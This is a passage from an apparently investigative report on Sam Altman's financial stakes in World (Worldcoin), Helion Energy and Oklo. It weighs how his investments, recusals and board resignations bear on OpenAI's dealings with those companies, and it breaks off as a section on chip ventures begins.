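In April 2024, Blania told Bloomberg that there were "some natural things in how we might and will work together", but nothing ready to announce (Rowe, 2024, *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin eyeing partnerships with PayPal and OpenAI*). The month before, Portugal's data regulator had ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting data for 90 days. Blania thought regulators were giving his company so much attention "just because of Sam" (PYMNTS, *Worldcoin Explores Partnership With OpenAI Amid Regulatory Pressure*). He also told TIME that Altman's prominence was one reason for delaying the American launch until 2025. Altman's double role has therefore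 brought World difficulties as well as publicity.

The Forbes report of January 2026 came closest to describing a real purchasing decision. It cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI was developing a social network for humans only, and The News International carried it in *OpenAI wants to create biometric social network to kill X's bot problem* (2026). The team of fewer than ten people had considered both Apple's Face ID and the Orb for checking users. According to the crypto news site HODL FM, OpenAI declined to comment and had set no launch date. It is unknown whether Altman had any part in suggesting the Orb.

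OpenAI could have a legitimate reason to choose the Orb. World is designed to catch people who open multiple accounts, whereas Face ID only confirms that a phone's owner is holding it, so someone with ten phones could still open ten accounts. However, millions of people already have Face ID, and few have visited an Orb. The choice would depend on how much OpenAI valued limiting each person to one account over easy sign-up, and Altman would have a personal interest in the decision.

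Worldcoin and OpenAI also share investors. Ithildin lists Andreessen Horowitz, Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman as backers of Tools for Humanity, and all three have also invested in OpenAI. Eightco, a listed company, holds nearly 302 million WLD and about $90 million of indirect exposure to OpenAI shares, according to one of its press releases on AAP. Shared investors are common in Silicon Valley and don't show that the companies coordinate. Altman is the only person publicly known to have held senior posts at both companies at once.

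### Where things stand in late 2026

World has found customers, but OpenAI was not among the partners it announced in April and October 2026. The April partners included Zoom, Docusign, Tinder and Okta, and Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck signed up in October, according to Nusca (2026) in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*.

OpenAI uses other suppliers for its own checks. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, a help page current in December 2026, names Persona as the company that verifies ages in Italy. Users there who lost their accounts by missing the deadline can recover them through Stripe, in which Altman owns a stake. The use of these suppliers is weak evidence that OpenAI has deliberately avoided World, because an ordinary World ID certifies that its holder is human but does not give their age. OpenAI may again face the choice of whether to use World as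 its agents act for people online. Tools for Humanity has been building a way for users to lend their World ID to an agent, so that a website can tell that a person authorised it.

World is also missing from the exhibit of nine companies in the Musk trial. Musk's lawyer had every reason to include it if he could show that it had done business with OpenAI, so its absence suggests that the two had no contract by then. The absence does not indicate the size of Altman's stake or whether there were talks that did not lead to a deal.

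### Does the token follow OpenAI's news?

If WLD's price follows OpenAI's fortunes, Altman's decisions at OpenAI could change the value of his tokens within hours. The clearest case is from November 2023. Schwartz reported that the token fell almost 10% after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then rose almost 40% as the board considered taking him back. One user on Worldcoin's chat server wrote that Altman and OpenAI were "the only reason why I am trading". Coincidence is unlikely because the price moved in both directions within days. But Altman was also Worldcoin's best-known founder, so traders may have been reacting to what happened to him rather than to OpenAI's business.

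The cause of WLD's largest rise is less clear. Its price went from $2.50 on 11 February 2024 to a record $9.11 on 23 February, in the days after OpenAI revealed its video model Sora. Schwartz (2024), in *The crypto token for Sam Altman’s eyeball-scanning startup Worldcoin*, thought enthusiasm for AI was the most likely cause. But the chipmaker Nvidia had also just published strong results, World was gaining users in Spain, and other AI-themed tokens rose in the same week.

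Two more recent episodes loosely fit the pattern. The token surged in January 2026 on the report about the social network, which the trade publication Biometric Update considered "mostly more noise". In June 2026 it rose over 19% in a day to $0.59, according to Asianet Newsable, after Eightco disclosed its holding. Some traders were also treating WLD as a stand-in for OpenAI shares, which were not yet publicly traded.

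Journalists picked all of these days because the price had moved. A proper test would cover every major OpenAI announcement, including those after which WLD's price barely changed, and subtract the same-day movements of Bitcoin and other AI tokens from WLD's.

Over the longer run, WLD's price has not followed OpenAI's valuation. Between February 2024 and June 2026, WLD lost about 94% of its value, while OpenAI's reported valuation rose roughly tenfold. Much of the fall is probably due to the growing supply of tokens. At most 143 million were in circulation at the launch in July 2023, and Eightco's figures on AAP imply about 3.6 billion in September 2026. WLD gives its holders no claim on OpenAI's profits, so it is a poor way to invest in the company's long-term growth.

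Short-term price movements could still matter to Altman, who knows OpenAI's announcements in advance. Nobody has produced evidence that he traded on such knowledge, and no public record shows whether he has sold any tokens.

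## Helion and its power agreements with OpenAI

Helion Energy, a company in Everett, Washington, that wants to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, has signed two contracts with OpenAI. It is Altman's largest known investment, and he was both chief executive of OpenAI and chairman of Helion from 2019 until March 2026. He testified that he stayed out of OpenAI's decisions about Helion, but also that he had suggested to OpenAI's board that the company work with Helion and had vouched for the deal. The Wall Street Journal reported that he later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion.

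### What Helion is building

Fusion releases energy by merging light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. No company has yet sold electricity made this way. Many designs would use the heat from fusion to drive a turbine, as in an ordinary power station, but Helion wants to draw current directly from the reaction.

*Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how Polaris, Helion's latest prototype, is supposed to generate electricity from fusion. The machine turns fuel into plasma, a gas of charged particles, and forms a ring of it at each end of a cylinder. It then drives the two rings together and squeezes them with a magnetic field until some of the nuclei fuse. The reaction changes the magnetic field, and that change produces an electric current. The machine repeats this process in pulses.

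Helion's fuel is a mixture of deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in seawater, and helium-3, which costs millions of dollars a litre. The company plans to make its own helium-3 by fusing deuterium. The mixture has to be much hotter than the fuel in other reactors. Helion (2026) announced that Polaris had exceeded 150 million degrees Celsius, and Fortune (2026) gave 100 million as the usual minimum for commercial fusion. A commercial reactor must also produce more electricity than it uses, and Helion has not shown that Polaris can do this.

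Helion is building its first power plant, Orion, in Malaga, Washington. Orion is meant to produce 50 megawatts, and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy its power. Helion also agreed that year to develop a 500-megawatt plant with the steelmaker Nucor, according to Mathur (2026) in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*.

### Altman's stake

Altman testified that he was friends with Helion's founders and first invested in 2015, Reuters reported. The Journal puts his first investment in 2014, according to Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*. The earlier date might refer to Y Combinator's investment, since Altman brought Helion into that programme shortly before he became its chairman in 2015, but no source explains the difference. (He became chairman of Oklo, a nuclear-fission company, in the same year.)

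Whichever date is right, Altman first backed Helion before he co-founded OpenAI, so that investment can't have been meant to profit from OpenAI's need for power. But most of his money went in later. He put $375 million into Helion in 2021, two years after becoming OpenAI's chief executive. According to Oninvest, he also took part in Helion's next funding round, announced in January 2025, by which time OpenAI had signed its first agreement with the company. The amount he invested in that round is not public.

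Altman confirmed in court that he owned roughly a third of Helion, but court disclosures put his stake at about $1.65 billion in late 2025, or about 31% of the company's most recent valuation at the time, $5.4 billion. Reuters' figure of $1.7 billion is probably the same number, rounded. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* gave "nearly $2 billion", which would be up to 37%. This looks like a looser rounding, since a full third would have been worth only $1.8 billion.

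The Journal's later estimate of Altman's stake, as reported by Wallstreetcn, is harder to explain. It was $4.1 billion, or about 26% of Helion. In June 2026, new investors paid $465 million for only 3% of the company, which would have diluted Altman's stake from 31% to about 30%, worth $4.6 billion. Helion may have issued other shares in the meantime, for example to its staff, or the Journal may have chosen a cautious figure.

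### From a suggestion in 2022 to an agreement in 2024

In late 2022, Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion. He testified that he also vouched for it as a good deal.

Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director until March 2023, recalled a proposal for a large energy supply agreement with Helion as one of several incidents that made her worry about Altman's candour. She testified that it was "super out of left field", since Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale, and the deal was unlike the others the board had considered. This was probably the proposal that Altman described, given when she left. Zilis has children with Musk, which is a reason for caution about her criticism, though she also said she considered Altman a friend.

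Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both had a financial interest in Helion. Local News Matters (2026) reports her testimony that the board knew about both interests and that neither man voted on the proposal. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 complained that they knew too little about his startup holdings, but her testimony suggests that he did not keep his interest in Helion from them.

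Microsoft signed its own contract with Helion in 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* notes that this also raised questions, because Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. Altman did not make Microsoft's decision, so he had no conflict of interest in the usual sense, but Microsoft had a reason to keep him happy. His defenders can argue that the contract suggests a much larger company thought Helion worth a deal before OpenAI signed anything. Google has since agreed to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a rival of Helion. A chief executive with no shares in any fusion company might well have wanted a similar contract.

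OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024 but has never bought or received power from the company. Altman told the court that the agreement gave OpenAI a chance to buy power later, according to GeekWire. Neither company has disclosed the price, the quantity or whether OpenAI paid anything for that chance.

Altman said that he had been "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign the agreement. He needed to step back on both sides because he owed a duty of loyalty to each company, as Helion's chairman and OpenAI's chief executive, and a higher electricity price would benefit Helion at OpenAI's expense.

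### SoftBank's investment

The Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Altman also asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, handled the Helion deal himself, which surprised some of his staff, according to the report. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 appears among the investors in the Helion round announced in January 2025.

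If the account is right, Altman had a conflict of interest that recusal at OpenAI could not have dealt with. OpenAI was not a party to the Helion investment, so its board had nothing to approve. But SoftBank was also negotiating to invest in OpenAI, and might have expected something in return for helping Altman's company, such as a lower price for its OpenAI shares. OpenAI's other owners would then have borne the cost. Helping Helion would have cost SoftBank relatively little, because the whole Helion round raised $425 million, about 1% of what SoftBank was planning to put into OpenAI.

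There is no evidence of such an exchange, and SoftBank may simply have liked the investment. Its Vision Fund 2 put more money into Helion in June 2026, at nearly three times the earlier valuation, which would be odd if the first investment had only been a favour. But asking a company for a personal benefit while negotiating with it on OpenAI's behalf is a problem even if the company agrees for good reasons, because nobody else at OpenAI can tell how the request affected the negotiation.

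### The $500 million proposal

Altman then proposed that OpenAI itself invest in Helion, according to the Journal's April 2026 report. Helion hoped to raise about $1 billion, and Altman suggested that OpenAI provide roughly half. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promise to demonstrate a breakthrough, but the deal would have valued it at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation.

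The table gives the value of a 31% stake at each of the three valuations, before any dilution.

| Valuation of Helion | Where it comes from | Value of a 31% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion | Funding round of January 2025 | $1.65 billion |
| $15.5 billion | Funding round of June 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| $35 billion | The proposed round, which did not take place | $10.7 billion |

An investment of $500 million by OpenAI would have helped raise the paper value of Altman's stake by about $9 billion. Dilution would have reduced that gain by roughly $300 million. He could not have sold the shares quickly at that price, and the valuation of a company without revenue can fall as fast as it rose. But he has borrowed against his startup shares before, and a lender may lend more against shares with a higher valuation. It is not public whether he has pledged his Helion shares.

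OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion for its $500 million. At the price other investors paid a few months later, in June 2026, the same share would have been worth about $220 million, less than half what OpenAI would have paid. The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, because OpenAI's backing might have persuaded others to pay more. It is also unclear who proposed the $35 billion valuation, and the investors providing the other half of the money might have agreed to it.

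A company that expects to need enormous amounts of electricity could have good reasons to fund a possible supplier. The money might get the first plants built sooner, and owning shares would let the company profit if the technology works, which buying power alone would not. But some OpenAI employees were concerned that Altman could benefit personally while OpenAI would not benefit directly, according to Oninvest's summary of the Journal report.

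Staff who reviewed the proposal also doubted whether Helion's technology would work, according to Business Today. OpenAI had set up an internal channel to discuss the deal, but some of these employees avoided it because they feared their messages could become evidence in a lawsuit. This is a bad sign for the review, though it may have been ordinary caution at a company that Musk was already suing. Employees had to judge a proposal from their own chief executive, and the most useful thing they could do was write down their doubts.

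OpenAI declined to invest in Helion. That decision is the best evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked, because Altman had wanted the deal and could have gained billions on paper from it. The available accounts do not establish who made the decision, or whether the main objection was to the conflict of interest, the price or doubts about whether Helion's physics would work.

### The right to buy 50 gigawatts

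However, OpenAI signed a second agreement with Helion in March 2026. It gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce, according to Business Today's account of the Journal report.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, reported during the talks that OpenAI would have a guaranteed share of Helion's production, initially 12.5%. That share would amount to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. The two sides were discussing only a basic framework, and many conditions were unmet, including the choice of a site. OpenAI declined to comment.

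These quantities are very large for a company with one small plant under construction. Five gigawatts equals the output of 100 plants the size of Orion, and 50 gigawatts equals 1,000. If the 5 gigawatts for OpenAI were 12.5% of production, Helion would have to generate 40 gigawatts, the output of 800 Orions, within about two years of starting up Orion. Even if each plant produced the 500 megawatts planned for Nucor, Helion would need 80 of them. The 2030 figure is best understood as a goal that neither side can count on.

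A right to buy electricity from Helion is much less risky for OpenAI than an obligation. If Helion fails, OpenAI gets no electricity and presumably pays for none. If Helion succeeds, OpenAI would be among the first customers able to buy its power. The agreement could therefore be sensible even if success is very unlikely, depending on the price of the power and any fee or deposit, none of which is public.

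But Helion could benefit from the agreement immediately. Business Today reports that the company has cited the contract to prospective investors. A potential order from OpenAI makes it easier to argue that Helion will find customers for everything it can build, which may raise its valuation years before it delivers any power. The House Oversight Committee has cited Helion in asking whether charitable funds could end up "artificially increasing the market value of other companies".

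Between January 2025 and June 2026, Helion's valuation rose by about $10 billion, and a 31% stake gained roughly $3 billion before dilution. The agreement with OpenAI can account for only part of this, because Polaris had set its temperature record in the meantime and investors were eager to fund potential power sources for data centres. But if the contract caused just a tenth of the rise, it would still have made Altman about $300 million richer on paper. OpenAI would not necessarily have lost anything, whereas the proposed investment would have put its own cash at risk.

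### How far the recusal went

Altman announced on 23 March 2026 that he had left Helion's board. According to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026), he said he could no longer hold both roles as Helion and OpenAI started to explore working together "at significant scale". He would keep his financial interest in Helion and recuse himself from any negotiations.

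Leaving Helion's board removed one of Altman's two duties, but he left only about two years after the companies signed their first agreement. On the day he announced his departure, Axios reported that talks on the much larger second agreement were already advanced, so they had probably begun while he was still chairman. Axios also reported that he had recused himself from the talks. In May, he testified that he knew about the second agreement but was not familiar with its details, which is consistent with his recusal.

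In court, Altman described the recusal more narrowly, as covering the decision to proceed and the final terms. Under this definition, he could propose and recommend a deal and still recuse himself from it, as he did with Helion. His recusal began after the stage at which he had the most influence.

Proposing a deal matters because a board usually considers only the options it is given. OpenAI could have compared offers from several energy companies, but no one mentions such a comparison in the published testimony. Directors who hear that their chief executive thinks a supplier is a good deal also start with a favourable opinion of it, and employees may be reluctant to tell him he is wrong.

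Vouching for Helion was a particular problem because the company publishes much less about its research than its competitors do, so outsiders can't easily check its claims. As chairman, Altman presumably knew more about Helion's progress than anyone else at OpenAI, so the board had reason to want his opinion, but also to distrust it, since he owned about a third of the company. The usual solution would be to let him answer factual questions and have an independent expert assess the technology. It is not known whether OpenAI hired one in 2022 or 2024.

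Altman could have mentioned Helion once, disclosed his stake and left the arguments to somebody else. The Journal's account of the $500 million proposal suggests that he was still pushing for a Helion deal years later, although he had formally stepped out of the decision. His defenders can fairly say that he told the board about his interest and did not vote or sign, that OpenAI turned down the proposal that would have benefited him most, and that it would be strange to forbid a chief executive from mentioning a promising supplier.

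Even a stricter recusal would not fully remove the conflict. Altman testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. He can stay out of every conversation about Helion and still affect its prospects when he decides how much electricity OpenAI needs or whether to sign a long contract with a Helion competitor. OpenAI could remove the conflict completely only by taking energy decisions away from him or having him sell his Helion shares.

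A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman "recused himself from a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI" and left Helion's board so that the companies could explore future partnerships. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said in 2024 that Altman was transparent about his investments. When the Journal asked Taylor for comment in 2026, he said that Altman was "so uniquely qualified to be leading this company". In these statements, neither the spokesperson nor Taylor addressed whether Altman should have been proposing deals with Helion, and Taylor did not mention conflicts of interest in his 2026 comment.

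### New money and a later timetable

After OpenAI declined to invest, Helion lowered its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. But in June 2026 Thrive Capital, a venture firm, led a $465 million round at a valuation of $15.5 billion, counting the new money. Helion added $35 million in September, bringing the round to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*).

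The price Thrive paid is weaker evidence of Helion's worth than a complete outsider's would be, because Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI and a strong supporter of Altman. It had reasons to stay on good terms with him, and it may have known that the collapse of Helion, his largest investment, could distract him from running OpenAI. Other investors in the round, such as Lux Capital and Ford's executive chairman, Bill Ford, have no such obvious tie, and they accepted the same valuation. But Helion already had an agreement with OpenAI when they invested, so even the price they paid is not independent of Altman's involvement in both companies.

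Helion has become more cautious about its schedule. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would start producing electricity by 2028. On the site, Helion now promises only "initial operations" that year and does not define the term. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. Siebens said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether the plant must also supply electricity by then. Helion and Microsoft declined to comment to Neuhauser.

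Helion has also changed its goal for Polaris. It originally said the prototype could demonstrate "net electricity", meaning more electricity than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. Now it aims only to demonstrate electricity from fusion, which could be far less than the machine consumes. Helion says the fusion industry had not defined "net electricity" well and that the term caused confusion. But as Neuhauser points out, the term is in common use, and every fusion developer is trying to reach that milestone.

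Two plasma physicists have questioned whether Helion's design can work. Timothée Nicolas, from France, calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he acknowledged that he is on the pessimistic side about fusion companies in general. Karl Lackner, from Germany, concluded that the nuclei in a power plant's fuel probably could not stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion assumes they can.

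Helion replied that it can recover the energy from each pulse before the nuclei cool, and much more efficiently than older estimates suggest. The efficiency of recovery determines how much energy fusion has to supply. In a hypothetical example where each pulse takes 100 units of electricity, fusion has to supply more than 5 units for the plant to produce net electricity if the machine recovers 95, but more than 20 if it recovers 80. Outsiders would need measurements from Polaris to settle the dispute, and Helion has released few.

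These doubts bear on Altman's advice to OpenAI. Serious physicists shared the concerns of the staff who questioned Helion's technology, and Helion was already known to have missed its 2024 target when Altman proposed the investment. Helion may still beat its rivals even if it is two or three years late, since nearly all of them are aiming for the 2030s. The quantities in the OpenAI agreement look much less attainable. Helion expects full power from its first 50-megawatt plant in 2029 or 2030, so it is unlikely to supply 5 gigawatts by 2030.

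The US government may also soon own part of Helion. In October 2026 the Commerce Department announced a plan to invest $175 million in exchange for non-voting shares, according to Stenlund's *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. The money would come from the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American semiconductor production. Helion would use it to develop and make chips and power modules that can handle the large electrical pulses in its machines. EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026) described the sum as an upper limit that depends on a final agreement, and said Helion would add $50 million of private investment.

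At June's valuation, $175 million would buy about 1.1% of the company. The award would give Helion a large backer that does not depend on Altman's goodwill, although Stenlund notes a different connection: Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, is the brother of President Trump's son-in-law. The award would pay for better components rather than electricity, so it is little evidence of whether Orion will run on time.

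## Oklo, a nuclear company Altman took public

Oklo, a company in Santa Clara, California, plans to build small nuclear power plants and sell much of their electricity to data centres. Altman invested in it early, became its chairman in 2015 and helped bring it to the New York Stock Exchange in May 2024. He resigned in April 2025, when Oklo announced that it might work with OpenAI. Neither company has announced a contract since.

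### The reactors

Oklo's reactors would use fission, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. Every nuclear power station operating today works this way, so Oklo, unlike Helion, doesn't have to prove that its basic physics can produce electricity. It still has to get a licence for a new kind of reactor and build it at a price customers will pay. Fortune (2023) wrote that Altman probably invested in both companies to cover the full range of advanced nuclear research.

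Oklo calls its design the Aurora powerhouse. Data Center Dynamics gave Aurora's planned output as 75 megawatts, less than a tenth of what a large conventional reactor produces. Aurora is a "fast" reactor, meaning that it does not slow the neutrons that split atoms. Ordinary reactors slow them with water. Fast reactors can get energy from material that ordinary ones leave as waste, and Oklo also wants to recycle used fuel. But Aurora needs uranium enriched well beyond the level in ordinary reactor fuel, and few companies can supply it.

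The first Aurora, in Idaho, is due to run on fuel recovered from an old experimental reactor. For later plants, Oklo (2026) announced contracts in November with Centrus, a uranium enrichment company. Centrus is to start deliveries in 2029 and supply enough fuel to run up to five Auroras for several years. Most of these reactors would presumably go to a planned campus in Ohio that would supply power to Meta, an OpenAI competitor. The campus is meant to produce 1.2 gigawatts, which would take 16 Auroras of 75 megawatts each. Meta is paying for some of the power in advance, and Oklo is using that money to help buy the fuel.

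### The shell company and its founder shares

Oklo went public by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, instead of selling new shares to the public, the usual route. A SPAC is a shell with no business of its own. Its organisers, called sponsors, list it on an exchange and sell shares in it, usually at $10 each. They put the money in a trust account and look for a private company to merge with, typically for about two years. When they find one, the SPAC's shareholders vote on the merger, and those who don't want to take part can get their money back. The merger gives the private company the remaining cash and the SPAC's place on the exchange.

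The sponsors' reward is founder shares, usually a fifth of the shell's stock, for which they pay almost nothing. Suppose they pay $25,000, a common price, for 12.5 million founder shares. If the share price falls from $10 to $4 after the merger, an outside investor loses 60%, but the sponsors' shares are worth $50 million. If they find no company to merge with, their founder shares become worthless. Sponsors therefore have a strong reason to complete a merger, even a bad one. Their founder shares also leave the other shareholders with a smaller part of the combined company.

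In July 2021, when Altman had been running OpenAI for two years, he and the investment firm Churchill Capital founded AltC, the SPAC that later merged with Oklo. AltC had 12.5 million founder shares. When the two companies announced their merger in July 2023, Oklo said that AltC's sponsor would subject all the founder shares it kept to "performance hurdles". Such hurdles usually mean that sponsors keep their shares only if the share price reaches certain levels, which gives them a reason to seek a good merger. Oklo's existing owners also agreed to exchange all their shares for stock in the combined company, so they did not cash out in the merger.

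Altman chaired Oklo and had co-founded AltC, the company that was buying it. AltC's outside investors wanted a low price for Oklo and Oklo's owners wanted a high one, so Altman had a conflict of interest in the merger, although OpenAI was not involved.

The shareholder vote gave AltC's investors limited protection. The founder shares made up 40% of the 31.4 million shares represented at the meeting, according to the results AltC filed with the SEC. Sponsors customarily promise to vote for their own merger. If AltC's sponsor did so and a simple majority was enough, the merger needed the support of only about 17% of the other shares represented. The right to withdraw protected investors better, because it did not depend on how anyone else voted. Investors who stayed in and held their shares until the end of 2024 did well, since Oklo's shares were then worth more than twice the usual $10.

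### What Altman owned

AltC's sponsor distributed its Oklo shares to its members on 14 November 2024, according to a filing published by CapEdge. Two companies owned by Michael Klein, the financier who controlled the sponsor's managing member, held 500,000 shares afterwards, equal to 4% of the original founder shares. As AltC's co-founder, Altman presumably received some of the rest, but the filing gives no figure for him.

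Altman's last known total holding was 6,650,402 shares, or 4.8% of Oklo, on 6 March 2025. The figure comes from PortfolioSavvy, an index of SEC filings, and probably combines founder shares with those from his early investment. The index also shows that his holding had fallen by about $81 million over a year. He may have sold those shares or passed them to others, such as investors in one of his funds.

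The table gives the value of 6.65 million shares on several dates, assuming Altman has not bought or sold any since March 2025, which outsiders cannot confirm. He may also have owned more shares at the end of 2024.

| Date | Price per share | Value of 6.65 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | $21.23 | $141 million |
| 22 September 2025 | $135.20 | $899 million |
| 31 December 2025 | $71.76 | $477 million |
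| 1 April 2026 | $50.50 | $336 million |
| 20 May 2026 | $58.04 | $386 million |

The two year-end prices are derived from the values Oklo put on its executives' unvested shares, and the others from PortfolioSavvy's records of insiders' holdings and sales. At the September 2025 price, Altman's stake would have been worth more than half as much as his stake in Helion, in which he had invested hundreds of millions of dollars. Just over six months later, the Oklo stake would have lost well over half its value. Oklo had no large earnings to support either price, so investors were mostly betting on future customers, and a contract with a company as prominent as OpenAI could quickly change how they valued Oklo.

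### Why he left

Altman resigned as chairman and director on 22 April 2025, and Jacob DeWitte, Oklo's co-founder and chief executive, became chairman. In the company's press release, Oklo's other co-founder, Caroline Cochran, said that Oklo would "continue to explore strategic partnerships with leading AI companies, including potentially with OpenAI". Altman said that as Oklo explored such partnerships, "now is the right time for me to step down".

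Neither of them used the words "conflict of interest", but the trade press did. Dalton (2025), in *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo*, reported that Altman was leaving the chair to avoid one before Oklo held talks with OpenAI about an energy supply agreement. This is a reasonable reading of the two statements, though it makes the talks sound more definite than Oklo did. NBC Miami's *Sam Altman steps down as Oklo board chair* more cautiously said that the move gave Oklo more freedom to work with OpenAI or other companies that need large data centres.

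Altman left Oklo's board before the company had any known agreement with OpenAI. That was better timing than at Helion, whose board he left a year later, after it had signed its first agreement with OpenAI. But by the time he left Oklo, he had been chairman for ten years, and for six of them he also ran OpenAI, which might need Oklo's electricity.

### No known contract with OpenAI

Oklo's absence from an exhibit in the Musk trial supports the view that OpenAI and Oklo have not signed any agreement. The exhibit, which Reuters published in May 2026, lists nine companies. Musk's lawyer would have had good reason to include Oklo, since Altman's stake, worth up to $477 million, would have been the third-largest on the list, behind Helion and Stripe.

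Oklo also had to disclose related-party transactions in its *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a listed company sends shareholders before their annual meeting. It reported only one since the start of 2025, an advisory contract with Klein's firm. Altman was a director for part of that period, so a significant deal with OpenAI should have appeared there too.

Finally, young companies usually publicise their famous customers. Oklo has publicised its agreement with Meta and even a non-binding agreement to supply the data-centre operator Switch, according to Deccan Herald. It would be strange for Oklo to keep quiet about a deal with OpenAI. The two companies could still be in private talks, which Oklo would not necessarily have to announce.

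So far, Altman's conflict of interest over Oklo is mostly potential. It would become actual if OpenAI considered buying Oklo's power, or chose another supplier when Oklo was a candidate. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has faced that choice. The Meta deal does mean that, if Altman still has his shares, he gains when a competitor of OpenAI secures electricity.

### What the stock market reveals

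Helion is private, and the public learned the size of Altman's stake in it mainly because Musk sued OpenAI. As a public company, Oklo has to disclose much more. Its directors and top executives must report their trades within two business days. DeWitte, for example, reported selling 60,000 of his directly held shares on 1 May 2026 at an average price of $69.61. Once a year, the company also lists what its directors, executives and largest shareholders own. Its proxy statement for 2025 shows that DeWitte received a $250,000 bonus for his work on a letter of intent with Equinix, another data-centre company.

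A public company must disclose related-party transactions, which are deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, a top executive or an owner of more than 5% has a significant interest. Oklo's policy also requires its audit committee to approve such deals in advance and to consider whether an unrelated party would have offered terms at least as good. The policy extends to companies that employ one of these people, so a substantial contract with OpenAI would have needed the committee's approval while Altman was on Oklo's board.

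These rules stopped applying to Altman when he resigned, because he was no longer a director and his 4.8% stake was just under the 5% threshold. If OpenAI signed a contract with Oklo today, Oklo would probably have to disclose it because of its size, but would not have to treat it as a related-party transaction or tell shareholders how many Oklo shares OpenAI's chief executive owns. His resignation removed this safeguard just when a deal with OpenAI was supposed to become easier. There is no sign that he planned this, and new share issues alone would have reduced his percentage over time.

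Oklo filed its 2025 proxy statement on the day Altman resigned. The ownership table gives holdings as of 7 April, when he was still chairman, but leaves him out. A year later the number of Oklo shares had grown by a quarter, so if his holding had not changed, it would have been 3.8% of the company.

Companies disclose even less about why directors leave. A listed company must report a resignation within four business days, but it must give the reason only if the director left over a disagreement with the company. Oklo's *Form 8-K* (2025), the required notice, reports that there was no disagreement and does not mention OpenAI. Investors learned about the possible partnership from the press release, which Oklo could have worded differently or not published.

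Going public doesn't guarantee close supervision by the board either. Oklo's directors had classed Altman as independent. The test for independence concerns a director's ties to Oklo, so leading OpenAI, a potential customer, did not disqualify him. He also sat on the committee responsible for corporate governance, which did not meet in 2024.

### Does resigning remove the conflict?

Altman's defenders can make a good case that leaving Oklo's board was the right remedy. As with Helion, he owed a duty of loyalty to both the seller and a possible buyer of electricity, and recusing himself at both companies would have left each without its leader's advice. Resigning ended the conflict between these duties. Oklo's managers also no longer answered to him, and he stopped receiving the board's confidential information, which could have given OpenAI an unfair advantage.

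His stake is also too small to give him control of Oklo, and he would receive little of any overpayment directly. If OpenAI paid Oklo $100 million too much, his 3.8% share would be $3.8 million before tax, a small sum for someone with Altman's fortune. If executives had to sell holdings of this size whenever a company they had invested in became a possible supplier, experienced investors might be reluctant to become executives.

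However, Altman could gain much more from a rise in Oklo's share price than from his share of the overpayment. If investors took an OpenAI contract as proof that Oklo was viable and the price rose 20% from its May 2026 level, 6.65 million shares would gain about $77 million. That would happen whether or not he was on Oklo's board, and even if OpenAI paid a fair price. He could also cash in the gain fairly easily, because Oklo's shares trade publicly and he no longer has to report his sales as a director would. To sell Helion shares, he would have to find a private buyer.

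The critics have the better argument as far as OpenAI is concerned. Resigning dealt with Altman's duty to Oklo, but OpenAI's concern is his financial interest, which depends on his shares. He also still runs OpenAI, the possible buyer, and spends much of his time there securing energy, according to his testimony as reported by GeekWire. OpenAI would have to keep him out of any choice between Oklo and its competitors, including the early stage when staff decide which suppliers to approach.

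Selling the shares would solve the problem more completely. Altman's holding in Oklo is small and easy to sell compared with a third of a private company, where the owner may struggle to find a buyer and a sale might damage the company. Oklo insiders sold about $345 million worth of shares in the year to May 2026. Altman would have to pay tax and give up any later gains, but OpenAI could then consider Oklo as it would any other supplier.

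## Chip ventures: Rain AI, Cerebras and Altman's plan for new factories

The chips in OpenAI's data centres cost much more than the electricity. Training a new model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and every answer ChatGPT gives takes more computing. The chips go out of date within a few years. OpenAI pays for them mostly through the rent on its computing power. Its confidential S-1 listed $665 billion in commitments to buy chips, energy and data centres, according to Wallstreetcn, relaying The Information. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) gave the same total. One percent of that is about 13 times the 2025 revenue of Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman owns shares, so an order that is minor for OpenAI can transform a young chip company.

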